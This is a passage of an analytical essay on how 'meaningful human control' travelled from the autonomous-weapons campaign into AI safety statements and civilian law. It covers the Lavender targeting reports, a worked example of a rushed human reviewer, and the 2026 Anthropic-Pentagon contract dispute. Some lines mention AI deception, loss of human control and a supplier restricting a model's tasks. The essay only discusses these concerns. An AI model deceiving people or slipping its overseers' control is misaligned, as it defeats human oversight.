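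MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, make a similarly modest proposal. They want the two countries to exchange technical practices on shared risks, such as cyberattacks and unreliable AI, instead of negotiating an agreement modeled on arms control. They would also pair senior officials with technical experts in each delegation. Their proposal seems more likely to produce a usable test than another declaration would, but it doesn't address who has authority over the technology's course, since two governments could exchange excellent safety practices and still race each other.

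### Weapons debate or AI safety research?

None of these statements on AI in general names the weapons campaign as its source, so the evidence that they derive from it is indirect and varies from text to text.

The case is strongest for China. Its ambassador Zhang Jun spoke to the UN Security Council in July 2023, three months before the initiative. In a single sentence of *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*, Zhang (2023) asked the international community to ensure that "risks beyond human control do not occur" and that "autonomous machine killing does not occur". He added that people must be able to press a stop button at critical moments. His government therefore had autonomous killing in mind while it was developing its general position on AI.

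On the *Artificial Intelligence Issues* page of China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the Department of Arms Control lists the 2023 initiative among its positions, together with a later paper on military AI. This also suggests a link to the weapons talks, since the same officials may well have worked on both subjects. But the page does not show who drafted the initiative's wording, and "human control" is ordinary English. The initiative also deals with military AI separately, and there it calls only for a "prudent and responsible attitude". If the drafters had taken human control from the weapons talks, it would probably appear in that passage too.

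Some of the same scientists and organisations appear in both debates. Max Tegmark signed the Oxford and Shanghai statements and is president of the Future of Life Institute, which funded the 2016 paper by Roff and Moyes on meaningful human control. Stuart Russell, who helped to start the dialogues, founded CHAI, which reported on the European Parliament's resolution on autonomous weapons in 2018. Both men therefore had ample opportunity to come across the campaign's phrase "meaningful human control" before 2023, but the IDAIS statements use "sufficient human control" and "loss of human control" instead.

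The link is weaker for the company employees. In 2026, nearly a thousand people at Google and OpenAI signed a different letter urging their employers to resist military pressure to loosen limits on the use of AI, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. The dispute had begun when Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its technology for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Some of the signatories may also have signed "Pacing the Frontier", but that letter is about the speed of AI research and does not use the weapons vocabulary.

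Most of these texts have a more direct origin in AI safety research, where the worry about controlling intelligent machines is much older than Article 36. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote that the first machine more intelligent than people would be the last invention they need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The Bletchley delegates used the research field's term "alignment", and the Shanghai signatories described deception by AI systems, which was not the subject of the weapons campaign. Article 36 was concerned with people giving meaningless approval, while Good was concerned with a machine that people may be unable to restrain even if they pay full attention.

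The campaign's exact phrase appears in one appeal about advanced AI. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* warns that it will become "increasingly difficult to exert meaningful human control in the coming years", and it urges governments to agree on verifiable red lines by the end of 2026. The wording is distinctive enough to suggest that it came from the weapons debate, perhaps through AI ethics, where the European Group on Ethics had been using it since 2018. But the danger the appeal describes, losing control of systems that far surpass human abilities, is a concern of AI safety research.

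## What changed in the meaning, and whether the change matters

The disarmament group Article 36 worried about people approving whatever a computer proposes. In April 2024 two Israeli publications, +972 Magazine and Local Call, reported that this had become routine when the Israeli army chose bombing targets in Gaza.

### The reports on Lavender, and the army's denial

Abraham (2024), in *'Lavender'*, cites six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war and who said that a program called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants and therefore as possible targets. One source said that staff often served only as a "rubber stamp", and described spending about "20 seconds" on a target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure that the target was male. The army reportedly knew that about one in ten of the program's marks was wrong, but did not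 require officers to look at the raw intelligence.

In *Israel's reported use of AI in its Gaza war*, Meyer (2024) cites unnamed officers whose claims he could not verify. They said that the program had learned from photos, phone data and social connections what known militants had in common, and then gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100. Its training data also included some civil defence workers.

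The army denied much of this in a statement published by The Guardian, *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024). It said that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives, and that the army used no AI to identify terrorists. It also said that its directives required analysts to make "independent examinations" of each target, and that its procedures required an individual assessment of the expected harm to civilians.

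The army described its rules and the officers described their practice, so both accounts could be largely true. Elliott (2024) reconciles them this way in *Expedient or Reckless?* and notes that the army did not explicitly deny the 20-second claim. He also argues from the pace of the bombing. The air force announced strikes on 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours, or 36 an hour, and Elliott guesses that about ten military lawyers were on duty at a time. Each lawyer would then have had almost 17 minutes per target, so his figures may suggest haste but do not support the 20-second claim.

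A former military lawyer replied under Elliott's article that not every target file needs a lawyer's review and that scholars should treat anonymous sources with extreme caution. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* points out that outsiders cannot fully judge the reports unless the army gives them access to its systems.

Even on the officers' account, Lavender was not an autonomous weapon, because a person authorised each strike. Specialists call such tools decision support systems.

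### One reviewer, two jobs

The figures in this example are invented, although two are similar to figures in the Lavender reports. A reviewer spends 20 seconds checking each flag that the software produces, and she overrides 2 in 100. She can see a name and a score but not the data behind them, and she can switch the system off.

In one version she works for an army. If she confirms a flag that marks someone as an enemy fighter, an aircraft attacks that person without anyone checking again. In the other she works for a benefits office. If she confirms a flag that marks a claim as fraudulent, the payments stop.

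She gets through 180 flags an hour, or 1,440 in an eight-hour shift. If the software is wrong only twice in 100 flags, she might be catching every error, so her low override rate does not prove that she is careless. But if it is wrong ten times in 100, and each of her overrides corrects a real error, she misses eight errors in every 100 flags, or about 115 a shift.

| Test | Flagged targets | Flagged benefit claims |
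|---|---|---|
| Article 36's demand of 2013 | Fails, because she lacks the information | Written only for attacks; she would fail it for the same reason |
| CCW wording of 2026 | Does not apply, because a person approves each target | Does not apply |
| Delft definition | Almost certainly fails | Depends on the software and on who set up the work |
| GDPR guidance of 2017–18 | Does not apply; she would fail it | Fails, so the decision counts as solely automated |
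| Article 14 of the AI Act | Does not apply to purely military systems | Passes on stopping and overriding; probably fails on understanding the output |

The reviewer meets only part of Article 36's test. She starts each attack by a positive act, and her name is on the record, but she does not know why the software flagged this person or who else is in the building. The off switch stops future flags but doesn't help her judge the current one.

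The CCW result is the strangest in the table because a nominal reviewer's click may take a weapon outside the definition of an autonomous weapon. The definition covers weapons that select and engage targets *without further human intervention*, and her click is an intervention. A clerk who clicks "confirm" might have taken a loan refusal outside Article 22 of the GDPR in the same way, but data protection authorities closed that gap by refusing to count token involvement. The CCW drafts recommend measures against automation bias, but only for weapons that already meet the definition.

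If the software fired unless the reviewer objected within 20 seconds, the weapon would be autonomous and the CCW wording would apply. Someone would have to determine from the expected effects that the attack was lawful. The reviewer could not do this, but a state might argue that a commander had done it when he adopted the list. The chair's words "directly or indirectly" allow that argument.

The Delft definition covers people and machine together, so her poor review does not settle whether there is meaningful human control. Suppose a claim becomes invalid above a certain income, and the software reads incomes from accurate tax records. The arrangement may then respond to the relevant reason without her help. It would still need someone who understands both the software and their own responsibility, perhaps the manager who set the pace. Software that scores phone contacts is much less likely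 to detect that a man has stopped fighting or that his children are at home, and the reviewer cannot supply that missing information.

The verdict on targets assumes that the relevant reasons are those in the law of war. If an officer deliberately chose 20 seconds because he wanted more strikes and accepted the errors, the system would respond very well to his own reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander can have meaningful control over an unlawful attack. Meyer makes the related point about Gaza that letting machines make life-or-death decisions is itself a human decision, "as is the level of oversight applied".

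For benefit claims, the two European laws give different results because they apply to different things. The GDPR guidance concerns each decision about an individual claimant, so the review fails the test because the reviewer lacks data, and the off switch makes no difference. The office may still keep the software without hiring better reviewers if a law authorises automated decisions and provides safeguards.

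Article 14 concerns the product, assuming it counts as high-risk. The switch and the override count in the provider's favour. If the software cannot show her the data, the provider has probably not enabled her to interpret its output. The office is at fault under Article 26 if it hid the data to save time. Neither article mentions 20 seconds, and neither yet applies to such systems.

Better review would be expensive but possible. With the full file and ten minutes for each flag, she would check six an hour, so the office would need 30 reviewers to keep up the old pace. If the reported figure of 37,000 names is right, reviewing Lavender's whole list at 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. At ten minutes each it takes about 6,170 hours, which a hundred analysts could finish in less than two working weeks. Ten minutes may still not be enough to judge whether someone is a fighter.

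### A single principle of responsibility?

Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues see the same core idea in every field: people should ultimately remain in control of a system and therefore be morally responsible for what it does. They cite work that applies this idea to surgical robots, smart homes, medical diagnosis and content moderation, as well as vehicles.

The example gives them a good argument. In both jobs, the reviewer is responsible for results she cannot assess, which breaks their rule that a person's responsibility should match her ability and authority. The rule explains the problem without any reference to missiles or money. It also suggests the same remedy for both, which is to give her the data and the time or to hold someone else responsible.

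But assigning responsibility may leave the harm unchanged. Suppose a general who knows the weapon's error rate signs an order that makes him alone answerable for every strike. The strikes would kill the same people, even though everyone would know whom to blame. Article 36 wanted a person to judge each attack before it happened, and blaming someone afterwards does not replace that judgment.

A defender of the Delft definition can reply that the general's system still fails to respond to the fact that someone is a civilian. That is right if the law of war supplies the relevant reasons, but then most of the strictness comes from the law of war, and the principle that the two fields share requires rather little by itself.

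### From a limit to a file

A less charitable reading is that drafters turned a limit on what people may hand over to machines into a duty that paperwork can satisfy. In 2013 the demand meant that an attack should not happen if nobody could judge it. The benefits office faces no such limit. It can produce a manual that mentions automation bias, a training certificate for the reviewer, and a description of the override button and the off switch. These documents may help the office or its supplier show compliance, but they don't give the reviewer any more than 20 seconds.

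The same thing could happen in armed forces. Project Ploughshares' *Submission to the UNSG on Artificial intelligence in the military domain* warns of "rubber-stamping", in which human oversight becomes superficial and meaningful human control suffers.

This reading is strong on the consequences but weaker on the history. European data law never contained Article 36's limit, since France regulated automated judgements in 1978 and the EU has long allowed exceptions. There is also a good reason for milder rules. An army cannot undo a strike, but the office can restore a payment that it stopped by mistake, with arrears. A family that misses its rent in the meantime may still suffer lasting harm.

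Records can also be more useful than the criticism suggests, because they help to expose token human involvement if someone independent can demand them. Uber lost in Amsterdam because judges could examine what its reviewers had done. Nobody outside the Israeli army can examine the reviews for Lavender. If a court could see how long each file stayed open on an analyst's screen, it could quickly check the claim that each review took about 20 seconds.

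### What is the person there for?

The phrase may never have had just one purpose. According to a summary by the Peace Research Institute Oslo, its researcher Jovana Davidovic argues in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that most policy proposals on AI in warfare rely on vague calls for "meaningful human control" or "appropriate human judgment". She wants policymakers to say why they want humans involved and to distinguish the purposes, types and targets of that involvement.

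The reviewer could be there for several reasons, and each calls for a different remedy:

- **To catch errors.** She catches two in ten at best. A second program that checked each flag against other records might catch more, so this purpose does not necessarily require a person.
- **To answer for the result.** The manager who set the pace is a better candidate than she is.
- **To make sure that a human being decides to kill.** Christof Heyns, the UN expert, asked whether anything else could ever be acceptable. No gain in accuracy would meet this concern, and neither does a glance to check that the target is male.
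- **To hear the person affected.** A benefit claimant can show her payslips and explain a gap in them. Nobody offers the person on a target list such a hearing.

The civilian laws mainly took up the aims of catching errors and giving people a hearing, while the concern about who decides to kill stayed mostly in the weapons debate. This explains much of the disagreement about whether the meaning changed.

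One objection to separating the purposes is that an organisation will choose whichever is easiest to serve. Vagueness was also politically useful. The ICRC's *The (im)possibility of meaningful human control for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2018) reported that there was no agreed definition, but that advocates and opponents of these weapons were coming to agree that some degree of human control was needed. They would probably have found this harder if they had first had to agree on why it was needed.

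Both problems are smaller if the drafters, not the organisation, name the purpose in the rule. They could name more than one, and require an army to show both that its reviewers catch errors and that someone has judged each attack. Of the three accounts, this one seems to explain the most, because it explains the common vocabulary without assuming that everyone wanted the same thing. The complaint about paperwork is still right on an important point, that a rule designed to catch errors is a poor substitute for a rule about who may decide to kill. Drafters who borrow an error-catching rule for weapons could lose the rule about who decides without noticing.

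Other scholars widen the question further. In *The Life Cycle of AI in the Military Domain (Part 2)*, Bode (2026) told a UN meeting that human agency was an "under-recognized dimension" of human judgement and control. In *l/legal War*, Suchman (2025) looks beyond the legality of autonomous weapons to the ways of thinking that sustain militarism, and extends meaningful human control from military operations to democratic governance. Careful judgement about each target would not answer her concern, because it leaves open whether a country should be at war at all.

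### Civilian law comes to the weapons talks

By 2026, ideas about human control were also moving from civilian law to the military debate. For example, according to UNODA, PEACEMOMO and the Geneva and Korean offices of the Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung, a German political foundation, organised a side event on 1 September on the "Retreat from 'Meaningful'". They used the EU and South Korean AI laws to examine how states could put "human judgment and control" into practice.

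Both laws exempt military AI, which makes the choice a little odd. The organisers evidently knew about the exemptions, since the title also includes "Security Exceptions". A side event has no formal role in the talks, and nothing in the accounts of the session links it to a change in the text.

The idea had support elsewhere in the UN. *Human rights in the shadow of military exceptionalism*, by Joris, Siatitsa and Falchetta, describes a three-day exchange on military AI beyond autonomous weapons that the UN's disarmament office held in June 2026. Giacomo Persi Paoli of UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, said at the exchange that states should build on the rules they already had for AI in general instead of starting from scratch.

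Joris and colleagues argue that companies often build military AI on the same general-purpose models as civilian AI and sell to both markets. The AI Act imposes duties directly on providers and deployers, whereas delegates at the exchange talked almost entirely about states. Delegates also gave little attention to human rights law, even though armies may train military AI on data from mass surveillance. The United States and Israel did not take an active part in the exchange.

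Some of the same people now work on both civilian and military AI. Jeroen van den Hoven, the Delft philosopher who was rapporteur for the European Group on Ethics, later sat on the drafting committee for GC REAIM's *Responsible by Design* (2025), a report on military AI. Thompson Chengeta, who had written about armed police robots, sat on the same committee.

The token involvement test in the GDPR guidance is probably the most useful part of civilian law for weapons rules to borrow. If states did not count approvals given without information or influence, an army could not take a weapon outside the definition by adding a reviewer who has 20 seconds. Other parts of civilian law would be much harder to transfer. The right to contest a decision after it takes effect cannot help someone an air strike has killed, so a military rule has to provide nearly all of its protection before the attack.

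### The contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, Anthropic, a civilian company, tried to set a limit on autonomous weapons by contract. It supplied its AI model Claude to the US Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Amodei (2026) says in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the contracts had never included mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Fortune (2026) reported a further ban on "lethal" or "kinetic" applications, which Amodei does not mention.

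The department wanted suppliers to accept "any lawful use". According to ASIS International's *Anthropic Refuses Pentagon Demand to Remove AI Security and Safety Guardrails*, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on 27 February to remove the limits. Amodei, the company's chief executive, refused on 26 February. He wrote that officials had threatened to label Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and to use the Defense Production Act to make it remove the safeguards. He called these threats contradictory, because one treated the company as a danger and the other treated Claude as essential.

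Amodei's case against autonomous weapons was mainly about reliability. He accepted partially autonomous weapons, such as those used in Ukraine, and thought fully autonomous ones might become critical to national defence. But he wrote that today's AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" to power them, and that without proper oversight the weapons could not exercise the judgement of trained troops. He offered to work with the department to make them more reliable. Better technology and safeguards could therefore remove his objection, though they might never remove Heyns's.

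Amodei defined fully autonomous weapons as those that "take humans out of the loop entirely" and automate both selecting and engaging targets. Read literally, this would not cover the case of the reviewer with 20 seconds, because she is still in the loop. It would also not cover Lavender, as the officers described it. When writing about weapons, he used "oversight" and "guardrails", words more typical of civilian AI policy, and did not use the phrase "human control".

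The department's answer concerned a different kind of control, Anthropic's control over Claude. The department carried out the threat and designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company sued. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled two to one for the department. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas as writing that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to block tasks the department considered authorised and necessary. The judges had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions", but in their view the label depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

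The argument against Anthropic's restrictions is serious, even for someone who shares the company's worries. A commander who depends on software that its maker can restrict does not fully control her equipment, and voters cannot remove a supplier as they can a government. Amodei himself wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions. The argument for the company is that a seller may say openly what its product should not do, and the customer can buy elsewhere. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson took a similar view in her dissent. She did not think that a supplier's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" was the kind of risk the law was meant to cover, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

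A federal judge in California, Rita Lin, had ruled for Anthropic in August in a separate case. Formosa Deportiva quotes her finding that officials had wanted "to make a public example" of the company for criticising the government. That decision still stands, and Anthropic is considering further review of the other ruling. Neither ruling settles how much human control a weapon needs. ETV Bharat reports that, for now, the department may keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it for department work.
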